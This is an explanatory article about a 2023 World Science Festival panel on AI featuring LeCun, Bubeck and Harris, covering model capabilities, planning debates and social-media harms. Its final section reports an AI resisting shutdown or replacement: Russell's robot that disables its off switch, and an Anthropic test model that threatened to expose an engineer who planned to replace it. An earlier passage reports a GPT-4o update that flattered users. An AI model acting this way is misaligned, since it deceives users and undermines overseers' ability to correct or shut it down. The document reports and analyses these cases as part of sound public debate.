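# The 2023 World Science Festival panel on AI with Yann LeCun, Sébastien Bubeck and Tristan Harris

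## What was the panel, and who took part?

"AI: Grappling with a New Kind of Intelligence" was a public discussion held by the World Science Festival, a New York organization that puts scientists in front of general audiences. It took place on September 21, 2023, and the festival released a video of it on November 24. The physicist Brian Greene moderated. His guests were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook; Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft; and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media who ran the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. They talked mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The guests disagreed about how much the models could do, how dangerous AI was and how fast governments should act.

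### The evening and the recording

The live event took place at the Gerald W. Lynch Theater on West 59th Street. Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *AI* (2023) lists it as running from 7:00 to 8:30 pm. It was on the first day of a long weekend of talks, all moderated by Greene and nearly all about physics. In a press release that August, the World Science Festival (2023) announced the talks as its first live events in the city since the pandemic.

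The festival's program page, World Science Festival's *AI* (2023), lists only the November date when the video went online. The panel took place two months earlier, so the speakers knew nothing of what happened in AI that October and November. The recording lasts about an hour and 55 minutes, about 25 minutes longer than the theater had scheduled.

The program was part of the festival's Big Ideas series, and the John Templeton Foundation is a major funder of the series. In its description of the 2022–2024 series, the foundation hoped for more than 50 million views and a public "excited rather than alienated by science." An evening on whether AI might do serious harm is a slightly awkward fit for that aim.

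The program page has no transcript. A mirror of the video's page, World Science Festival's *AI* (2023), keeps the festival's own list of chapters and a long timestamped summary that a viewer posted as a comment. The summary is useful for finding who raised what and when, but not for quoting anyone. It attributes Euclid's proof about prime numbers to somebody named "Yuk," so it was probably made from automatic captions. The other comments split over LeCun and Harris. Some viewers admired LeCun's composure, while others found him complacent and wished Harris had had more time.

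### The running order

After Greene's introduction, LeCun joins at 7:32, and for the next half hour they discuss how to build an intelligent machine and whether to model it on human intelligence. According to the viewer's notes, LeCun proposed starting with something more like a cat. Bubeck joins at 37:25. His part includes a poem that Greene's chapter list credits to ChatGPT, as well as chapters on what happens inside GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest released model at the time) and how much data a language model needs.

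Harris joins the panel at 1:11:20. The remaining chapters cover the profit motive, AI in social media, whether people are right to blame new technology for cultural change, training data, and where AI will be in five to ten years. Regulation has no chapter, but according to the viewer's notes, the panel discussed a six-month moratorium at about 1:40:00, just before the closing round of predictions. The credits start at 1:54:45.

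The festival had advertised the evening with two questions, one about what the advances in AI reveal about intelligence and one about how to use them for "a safe and fertile future." Greene took them in that order, so the audience heard 64 minutes, not counting his introduction, about how the systems work and where they fall short before the main discussion of harm began. This surely helped people new to the subject, who had some idea of what a language model was before the panel turned to its dangers.

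It also tilted the discussion a little. LeCun's case that language models are limited came first, and a listener could easily have found it reassuring during the last part of the evening, even though limited systems can also do damage. The software that ranks posts on social media, which Harris offered as his warning, is far simpler than GPT-4. Harris also had only 43 minutes, shared with three other people, to cover incentives, social media, misuse, the pace of development and the future.

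### The speakers and what their employers had at stake

LeCun had worked since the 1980s on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Engineers train these programs instead of writing out their behavior by hand. Two days before the panel, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) described his career to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional networks there, a design that later became the standard way for computers to recognize images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Facebook hired him in 2013 to create its AI research division, and he kept the New York University professorship he had held since 2003.

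Meta had a stake in nearly everything on the evening's agenda. It was publishing its Llama models for others to download, and it owned the social network that Harris cited as a warning. LeCun told the senators that his job did not involve developing products or policies, but that he advised the company on AI strategy. His views can't be explained by Meta's interests alone, however. Meta was investing in language models, and LeCun used his half hour on stage to argue that a different kind of system would replace them.

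Bubeck was a Partner Research Manager at Microsoft Research, according to the program page. He had won awards for mathematical work on optimization (finding good settings for a model) and robustness (how well a model keeps working when its inputs change). He was an obvious guest in 2023 because he had recently led a Microsoft team that tested an early version of GPT-4 and was impressed by it.

In January 2023, Bubeck's employer, Microsoft, announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4 (Microsoft, 2023). It was Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI, after those of 2019 and 2021, and it let each company sell the resulting technology. DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's technology into its own software. So when Bubeck praised GPT-4, he was praising something his employer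 had helped to pay for. But the partnership also let his team examine the model before the public could, and few people outside OpenAI had spent as long with it.

Harris, a former Google design ethicist, was co-founder and executive director of the Center for Humane Technology. The center had no AI product to sell, but its influence depended on people taking seriously its warnings, first about social media and by 2023 about AI as well.

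The dispute over Meta's models was well under way before the panel. Eight days earlier, Harris attended the first of the Senate's "AI Insight Forums" in Washington. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the closed meeting brought technology executives together with Senate leaders. In Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, a podcast episode from the following week, Harris recounted what it was like to criticize Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On September 19, LeCun defended Meta's open approach to a Senate committee.

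Greene, who co-founded the festival, came from outside the field. He is a professor of physics and mathematics at Columbia University, known for his work on string theory and his popular books about it.

### The public argument in 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 with no advance notice. By July 2023 more than 100 million people had tried it, according to Moment (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and an open letter that month called for a six-month pause in training anything stronger. In May several hundred researchers and executives, among them Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

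The three people who had shared a prize for making modern neural networks work disagreed about whether to fear them. LeCun told *MIT Technology Review* that the fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous," as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Bengio urged the Senate to act. In *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, he described himself and many others as "surprised and concerned" by the leap that ChatGPT represented.

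Extinction was only one of the disputes about AI. In *AI Risks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described the public debate as a fight among factions: people who worried about the far future, people alarmed by the chatbots and faked videos already in circulation, and people with revenue in mind.

Between the taping and the release, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. LeCun also took a harder line. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that at the end of October he accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Three hours after the video was posted, one viewer called parts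 of it obsolete.

Three days after the release, the physicist Sean Carroll published *AI Thinks Different* (2023), an account of his thoughts on language models. Carroll was on the festival's bill that same September weekend for a panel on quantum mechanics. He called it "extremely misleading" to use words like "intelligence" and "values" about these systems without first working out what the words mean in that context. This criticism fairly applies to the AI panel, whose title included the phrase "a New Kind of Intelligence".

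### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use made-up numbers, after "She unlocked the door with her" it might give 0.6 to "key," 0.1 to "phone," a little to "teeth" and almost nothing to "Tuesday." The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Researchers call a model autoregressive if it produces each token based on all the tokens before it.

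The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. Large models in 2023 had hundreds of billions of parameters, though OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-4. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless. Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The software takes a passage of existing text, hides what comes next and has the network predict it.

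Suppose the hidden word was "key" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2. The software calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.6 here. The penalty would have been about 0.5 at a probability of 0.6, and zero at a probability of 1. The software then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the penalty, moves all the parameters slightly in those directions, and goes on to the next example.

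This is self-supervised learning. In the older, supervised kind, people first had to label the data, for instance by marking thousands of photographs "cat" or "dog." Here the correct answer is the next word, which is already in the text, so engineers can use almost anything people have written. In his Senate testimony, LeCun described it as training a model "to fill in the blanks."

Large language models are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Google trained its PaLM 2 model on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. LeCun estimated in that interview that a person would need 170,000 years to read ten trillion tokens. *Highlights* puts the figure at about 95,000 years of reading without a break.

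The "T" in GPT stands for transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is called attention. For each token, the network weights every earlier token by its relevance to the current one, then blends in their information in proportion to those weights. In the example, heavy weights on "unlocked" and "door" raise the probability of "key." If "unlocked" were changed to "painted," "brush" should become more likely than "key." A transformer repeats this process through many layers. It can also process all the positions in a training passage at once, while earlier designs had to process the words in sequence. This parallel processing made training on trillions of tokens practical.

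After this training, a network continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies.

No one on stage disputed this mechanism. Although LeCun has a reputation as a skeptic, he told the senators that a model learning to fill in blanks comes to represent the meaning of a text as well as its style and syntax, and that the results had surprised experts, including him. But he denied that fluency amounted to human-level intelligence. He said language models had "limited abilities to reason" and pointed out that no AI system of the time could learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a child readily can.

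## Did GPT-4 understand and plan, or only handle language?

LeCun and Bubeck disagreed about how capable GPT-4 was. According to the viewer's notes on the World Science Festival video, LeCun argued that skill with language isn't intelligence, and that systems like GPT-4 were narrow and understood little of the physical world. Bubeck had doubted that transformers would get very far until GPT-4 changed his mind, and he thought it could reason. They disagreed more about what it would take to build a system that could plan than about whether GPT-4 could. The notes on Bubeck's part say that GPT-4 reasoned effectively but lacked "true planning abilities."

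### LeCun's case

LeCun explained his view at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast six months after the taping (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said people assume that anything fluent has the rest of human intelligence too, and that with language models "we're fooled by their fluency." He listed four abilities that these models lacked or had only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning.

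He used "planning" to mean working out an answer before putting it into words. He speaks French and English, and he thinks about a mathematical idea in much the same way whichever language he ends up using. An autoregressive model goes straight from one token to the next, without this separate stage.

He also pointed out that a language model's network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. A person spends longer on a harder problem, but a language model can put in more work only by writing more tokens.

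LeCun accepted that companies could train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people commonly ask. But he expected trouble with the enormous variety of rarer questions. He said that replacing a few words of an English question with their equivalents in another language could turn a good answer into nonsense.

The models of the time failed in these ways, but that doesn't show the failures were permanent. LeCun argued from probability that they were.

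### The error argument

Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere wrong, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that one token is right is then 1 − e, and the chance that all n tokens in a row are right is (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. To get a 1,000-token answer right nine times in ten, a model would need an error rate of about one in 9,500 tokens. LeCun was using this argument in talks that spring. According to an attendee's notes, bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said the problem was "not fixable with current architecture."

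The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption." The formula also treats every error as fatal, although a model that writes a wrong step can go back and correct it. And it fits best where only one response is correct. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the problem for that case, but most questions have many good answers. According to the paper, accumulating errors show how a model can fail to carry out a plan as it writes, but not that it could never have learned one.

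In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues replied directly to LeCun. They argue that whether a long answer is right depends on only a few tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, and that most of the others follow from grammar and the preceding text. If k of the n tokens are critical and have error rate a, and the rest have a much lower rate b, the chance of a correct answer is roughly (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k).

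At the 9% share they cite for ordinary text, a 1,000-token answer has 90 critical tokens. If each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are never wrong, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. They also point out that a model's reasoning mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next, so taking the most common answer from several attempts can remove many of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised one model's score by 17.9 percentage points.

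This reply has a gap, however. If critical tokens stay at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token answer has 900 of them, and its chance of being right falls to about 0.01%. The decay is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. This is plausible, since a long argument may depend on only a few decisions, but they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together.

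Errors that aren't independent can also make long answers less reliable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which mistakes stay in the text and make later steps more likely to go wrong. If each step has a base error rate q and earlier errors add to later ones with strength c, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1), which rises as the answer gets longer. This too is an illustration, with no values fitted to data.

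So the formula can't show whether language models are doomed. That depends on whether a model catches its mistakes faster than it makes them, and researchers have to test models to find out.

### How much a child sees

LeCun's other argument compares how much data children and language models take in. He told Fridman that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. Over those 57.6 million seconds, the child receives about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes. A large language model of the time learned from about 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in over 50 times as much.

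The multiplication is right, but the optic nerve figure is uncertain. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of about 2 megabytes per second, at which the child would have seen only about six times as much data as the model. The published versions of the calculation also disagree. The Decoder, reporting on a late 2025 debate between LeCun and the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, gives the same 20 megabytes per second but a total of only 10^14 bytes. At that rate the total should be ten times larger. In this version the child has seen about as much data as a large language model, because the child's total is lower and the models' training text had grown.

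The comparison went from "50 times more" to "about the same" in under two years, yet LeCun drew the same conclusion both times, so that conclusion can't depend on the byte count. The byte count is also a poor measure, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is already condensed.

LeCun's better point is that text leaves out most of the basic physics a baby picks up by watching things fall, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. Fridman objected that text implies a lot of it, and that a reader could learn from enough jokes about dropped cups that cups fall and break. LeCun didn't think text implied nearly enough.

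### World models and JEPA

LeCun's proposed replacement, which he calls objective-driven AI, starts from a goal. In the talk that bitdribble summarized, a perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. A world model takes that state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. By repeating this, the system can predict where a sequence of actions would lead. A cost module then gives each predicted outcome a number, lower for better outcomes, and a search procedure looks for the sequence with the lowest total. LeCun's example was a robot with a draining battery. Nobody tells it to find a socket, but the predicted futures in which it plugs itself in have the lowest totals.

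Control engineers have used this kind of planning for decades, usually with a world model that people write by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn the world model, largely from video. He also wants it to plan at several levels, because nobody can plan a trip to New York one muscle movement at a time. The top level might decide to catch a train, the next to get to the station, and the one below that to walk out of the door. In 2023 he said that no AI system could learn to plan at several levels like this. He also claims that such systems would be safe, because designers can write limits into their objectives.

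A model can give a probability to every token in a vocabulary, but no one can list every possible next frame of a video, which makes learning from video difficult. If a camera pans across a room, a system might reasonably expect more wall, but it can't know the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had tried for about ten years to learn from video by predicting pixels, and had failed.

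JEPA, his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, avoids predicting details such as the carpet. One network, an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarizes it. Another encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor then estimates the second summary from the first, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the real summary. The summaries don't have to include unpredictable details, so the encoders can learn to leave them out. But if both encoders always give the same output, the predictions are perfectly accurate while the summaries contain no information about the video. Researchers call this collapse, and every version of JEPA needs some way to prevent it.

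Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built a version at Meta and tested it on robot arms (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). They trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, their world model, on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded movements. To give the arm a task, they showed the system a photograph of the desired result. The software sampled many possible actions and predicted the encoder's summary of the scene after each one. It kept the actions whose predicted summaries were closest to the photograph's summary, then sampled again around them. The arm made the first move of the best plan, and the system observed the scene again and replanned.

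V-JEPA 2 worked on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. In three reaching tasks, the gripper ended up less than 4 centimeters from its goal. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, while a rival system that planned by generating video took 4 minutes. V-JEPA 2 was also better at grasping and moving objects.

This is evidence that the design can work, though for modest tasks. For the arm to pick something up and put it down elsewhere, the researchers had to supply photographs of two intermediate stages, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. People still did the higher-level planning, which LeCun had called unsolved.

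The robot's world model is also autoregressive. It is a transformer that predicts a summary of the next frame from the summaries of earlier frames, and the team added a training step to stop errors from building up. So LeCun's objection to language models must be about what they predict and whether they search among possible outcomes, not simply that they predict one step at a time.

### Bubeck's demonstrations

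Bubeck's evidence came from testing an early version of GPT-4. In March 2023, he and his Microsoft colleagues had published a long collection of these tests in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, where they argued that one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete version of a system with general, human-like intelligence. He presented two of the paper's best-known examples at the panel.

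One example was GPT-4's rhyming version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If the list of primes were finite, you could multiply them all together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of one, so the result would have a prime factor missing from the list. The proof is in many textbooks, so the model didn't discover anything, but it had to keep the logic in order while making the lines rhyme. The poem is consistent with a skeptical reading, also recorded in the viewer's notes, that such models are very good at retrieving and adapting what they have read but can fail in entirely new situations.

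The other example was a unicorn that Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 to draw in TikZ, a language used mostly for diagrams in scientific papers, where every shape needs coordinates. The drawing was crude but recognizable, and much better than ChatGPT's attempt. In the paper, the team also removed the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, and GPT-4 put it on the head. This is harder to explain as retrieval. The version they tested had learned only from text, so it must have picked up something about how the parts of an animal fit together. That counts against the strongest form of LeCun's claim, although placing a horn takes far less knowledge of the physical world than loading a dishwasher.

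*Sparks* also reported failures, some of which support LeCun. The team gave GPT-4 sums of the form 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. It got 58% of them right when the numbers were from 0 to 9, and none when they were between 99 and 199. It also failed to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first and still made sense, which requires thinking of the last line before committing to the first. The team blamed the way the model writes, one word after another with no chance to go back.

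But when they told GPT-4 to write out every intermediate step of the arithmetic before answering, it got 100% right for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. The same model did more computation because it wrote more tokens, which was the only way around the fixed amount of computation per token that LeCun described.

### New architecture or more scale?

The panel didn't settle whether planning needs a new architecture or would emerge as companies made the existing kind of model larger. LeCun held the first view. The viewer who took notes wrote only that "some" held the second. Brown later defended the second view against LeCun in the debate that The Decoder covered. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, a simple rule that produces complicated results if it runs long enough, and pointed out that language models were solving Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training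 data.

The outcome was somewhere in between. From 2024 on, companies trained "reasoning models," which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The training relied largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and the successful attempts are made more likely. The gains didn't need LeCun's new architecture, since the network was still a transformer that produced tokens, but they also didn't come just from making the model bigger and giving it more text.

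Mathematics has been the most striking test. Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI in 2024 and now leads its mathematical research. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems, after giving an internal model about 4,000 to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried, which is still astonishing because mathematicians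 had been unable to solve them.

One of the computer-checked results, like the poem, is about primes. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Mathematicians had previously been able to rule them out in only a thin part of it. The paper is 199 pages long, and it's hard to see how anything could write that without planning in some useful sense of the word.

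The release also tests the error argument. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 1 million to 20 million tokens. If one token in a hundred is wrong, the chance of a million flawless tokens is a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. But the model could make errors as long as it dropped the attempts that failed and ended up with a proof that held.

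### What LeCun concedes, and his prediction

Six days after the release, LeCun said in Seoul that current AI reproduces knowledge humanity has already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun of the Korean news site iNews24. That is a large exception, given that he had said in 2024 that language models "certainly can't plan."

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can learn from its own attempts without a person grading them. More often, he said, a person has to judge which answers were good. Companies can also have experts write answers for a model to learn from, but that gets "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and some questions will always fall outside the training. On those questions, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly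 looks totally stupid." LeCun had raised the same worry about rare questions with Fridman, and it is strongest where no computer can check the answers.

LeCun also continues to cite the limits of robots as evidence. In the debate with Brown he pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, and in Seoul he said that robots would need an entirely new kind of system to handle tasks they hadn't trained for. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Its first funding round was a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Both men now work for companies that depend on their side of the argument.

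According to the viewer's notes, LeCun predicted on stage that objective-driven AI with world models would replace autoregressive language models within five years, by September 2028. He had made a similar prediction at Northeastern that May, which bitdribble's notes record as "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them."

Whether today's systems count against his prediction depends on what he meant by "them." In the same notes, he allows that a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs." If only pure models count, much of his prediction has come true, since the leading systems now reason at length and many work as agents, using tools and checking the results. Outsiders can't tell how much the model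 behind the October proofs searches internally. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that mathematicians have no access to the system.

That reading is too generous to LeCun, though. He predicted that a different design would replace language models, not that they would get better at reasoning by writing more text and checking it. In 2024 he told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of language models. Today's agents still run on models that produce one token after another, and people use them far more than they did in 2023. LeCun was right that the models needed some way to use more computation on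 harder problems, but so far he has been wrong that this would require a different design.

He has 21 months left, and he expects the alternative to take longer. In April 2026 he told Brown University that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that the field was "on a good path towards human intelligence."

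## Could AI do serious harm, and is social media a warning?

Harris worried about how companies decide what to build. His warning didn't depend on GPT-4 being intelligent, because he thought the software that picks posts for a Facebook feed had already done enormous damage, even though it can't plan or hold a conversation. LeCun disputed Harris's account of the history of social media, and he argued that intelligent machines would have no wish to dominate anyone.

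### The incentive argument

Harris had been making his case all year. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that in January 2023 he and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, interviewed "the top 100 people in AI." They turned the interviews into a talk, "The A.I. Dilemma," which they gave before GPT-4 came out. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies build what their incentives reward.
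2. Social media companies made money from attention, so they built software to capture as much of it as possible. The software caused addiction, polarization and the spread of false news, which nobody had intended.
3. AI companies gain by releasing new capabilities before their rivals do.
4. So AI will also do harm that nobody chose, unless the incentives change.

Harris and Raskin said that any technology that confers power starts a race that no single company can stop. They expected chatbot makers to compete for intimacy, and thought the winner would be whichever company's chatbot became a person's closest confidant.

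The last step is too strong. Companies also answer to customers, courts and regulators, and a firm that sells software to businesses loses money when the software works badly. So the argument depends heavily on social media as a case where those restraints existed and didn't work.

The talk also cited a statistic that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. It came from a 2022 survey in which fewer than 200 people answered that question. The same group later surveyed 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Harris's number was about right, though it measures researchers' worry rather than the actual danger of AI.

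### Did Facebook do what Harris said?

On stage, Harris gave the example of the Facebook feature that recommends groups to join. According to the viewer's notes on the World Science Festival video, Facebook designed the feature to increase engagement, and it led people into extremist groups despite the company's policies. LeCun replied that polarization is older than social media and that people have always blamed new technologies for society's troubles.

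The evidence suggests that both were right. In a 2016 internal presentation, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in May 2020, Facebook researchers wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." The figure doesn't show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway, or whether joining changed their views. But because it came from Facebook's own researchers, it's hard to attribute to a habit of blaming new technology. Facebook stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the 2020 election and later made the change permanent.

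Survey evidence also supports LeCun's history. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used four decades of surveys from twelve wealthy countries to measure how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the others. In the United States, the gap grew from about 27 points on a 100-point scale in 1978 to about 46 in 2016, the largest rise of the twelve. Much of that rise came before Facebook existed. In six of the countries the gap shrank, although people there use social media as well. These trends rule out social media as a sufficient explanation, but it may still have made things worse than they would otherwise have been.

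Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In late 2020, academics working with Meta changed what consenting American users saw for three months. In one experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on Facebook, but they became no less polarized. In another of about the same size, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes. Both teams published in July 2023, so LeCun had recent evidence to support his position at the panel.

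The two experiments were weaker evidence than they looked. Neither tested group recommendations, and they ran for three months near the end of an election campaign, which is late to start undoing years of influence. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study to limit misinformation, so the ordinary feed had less of it than usual.

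Two newer experiments were run on X. In one, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings toward that party by about two points out of 100, roughly as much as feelings in the United States had shifted in three years. Showing them more of these posts had the opposite effect.

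Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 X users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning ranking on moved people's opinions on some political issues to the right, but turning it off didn't move them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This could help explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since they tested only the effect of turning ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties from turning ranking on or off.

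In 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found against technology companies in two cases about harm to children. The podcast listing Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight* describes the verdicts as finding Meta and Google liable for addictive, harmful products and for failing to protect children from exploitation. The verdicts don't settle a scientific question and weren't about polarization, but they do support the part of Harris's second step that concerns addiction, which LeCun's point about polarization didn't address.

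At the New York Academy of Sciences the following March, LeCun gave another defense of AI on social media. He said that AI tools flagged 20 to 25% of hate speech in late 2017 and 96% five years later, and that AI was "actually the solution" (Fetty, 2024, *Yann LeCun Emphasizes the Promise of AI*).

Meta's published rate is the share of the hateful posts it acted on that software found before a user complained, so it doesn't show how much hate speech stays up. If people publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 50, of which software found 48, the rate is 96% even though 950 posts are still up. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech.

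### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Flattery is the best evidence that it does. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. This is close to Harris's second step, because the company optimized for approval and got behavior it hadn't intended. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than Facebook dealt with its group recommendations.

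In early 2026 Harris said that "now we have the receipts" while introducing *The Race to Build God*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode based on his discussion with Bengio at that January's World Economic Forum in Davos. He cited the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, cases his organization has worked on, and a 13% drop in work for people in jobs exposed to AI. The 13% figure appears to come from a 2025 Stanford study, where it applied only to workers aged 22 to 25 and was relative to less exposed jobs.

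The comparison with social media is weaker on business models. Social networks make money from advertising, so they benefit from every extra minute of attention. A company that sells subscriptions can lose money on its heaviest users, and one that sells a coding assistant has good reason to want the work finished quickly. Harris's third step doesn't depend on the business model, because companies face pressure to release first whatever they sell. But that pressure doesn't indicate which harms to expect, as the pursuit of attention did for social media.

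### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun's second argument, about a more extreme danger, was that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which in humans comes from our social nature. He had given a longer version that June to The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. Humans, chimpanzees and baboons live in hierarchies, he said, so evolution gave them a drive for dominance. Orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, have no such drive. He added that the people who want to be leaders generally aren't the smartest.

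This is sensible, but it doesn't answer Harris's concern about feed-ranking software, which has no desires. It also doesn't address the usual argument for worrying about advanced AI, that a machine with no drive to dominate could still resist people because resisting helped it finish a task.

In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time when nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so the robot will disable it, even with no fear of death or desire for power.

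LeCun replied that nobody competent would build a powerful machine with such a bare objective, and that the designers would add safeguards. In this example he's right: if the robot receives a penalty of more than 0.09 on the same scale for disabling the switch, it leaves the switch alone. But the penalty works because the designers thought of the switch. They would also need to have thought of other things the robot could do, such as locking the kitchen door.

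In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues supported part of Russell's point by proving that in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep one's options open, which usually means staying switched on. Their theorem concerns perfect decision-makers, so it doesn't establish how often a trained network will behave this way. Hinton still makes the argument informally. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people," even if no one gives them a malicious goal.

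The orangutan comparison has another problem. Language models were shaped by human writing rather than evolution, but that writing is full of people who want to survive and get their way. Bengio made this point at Davos, describing an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. The model learned from them that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him.

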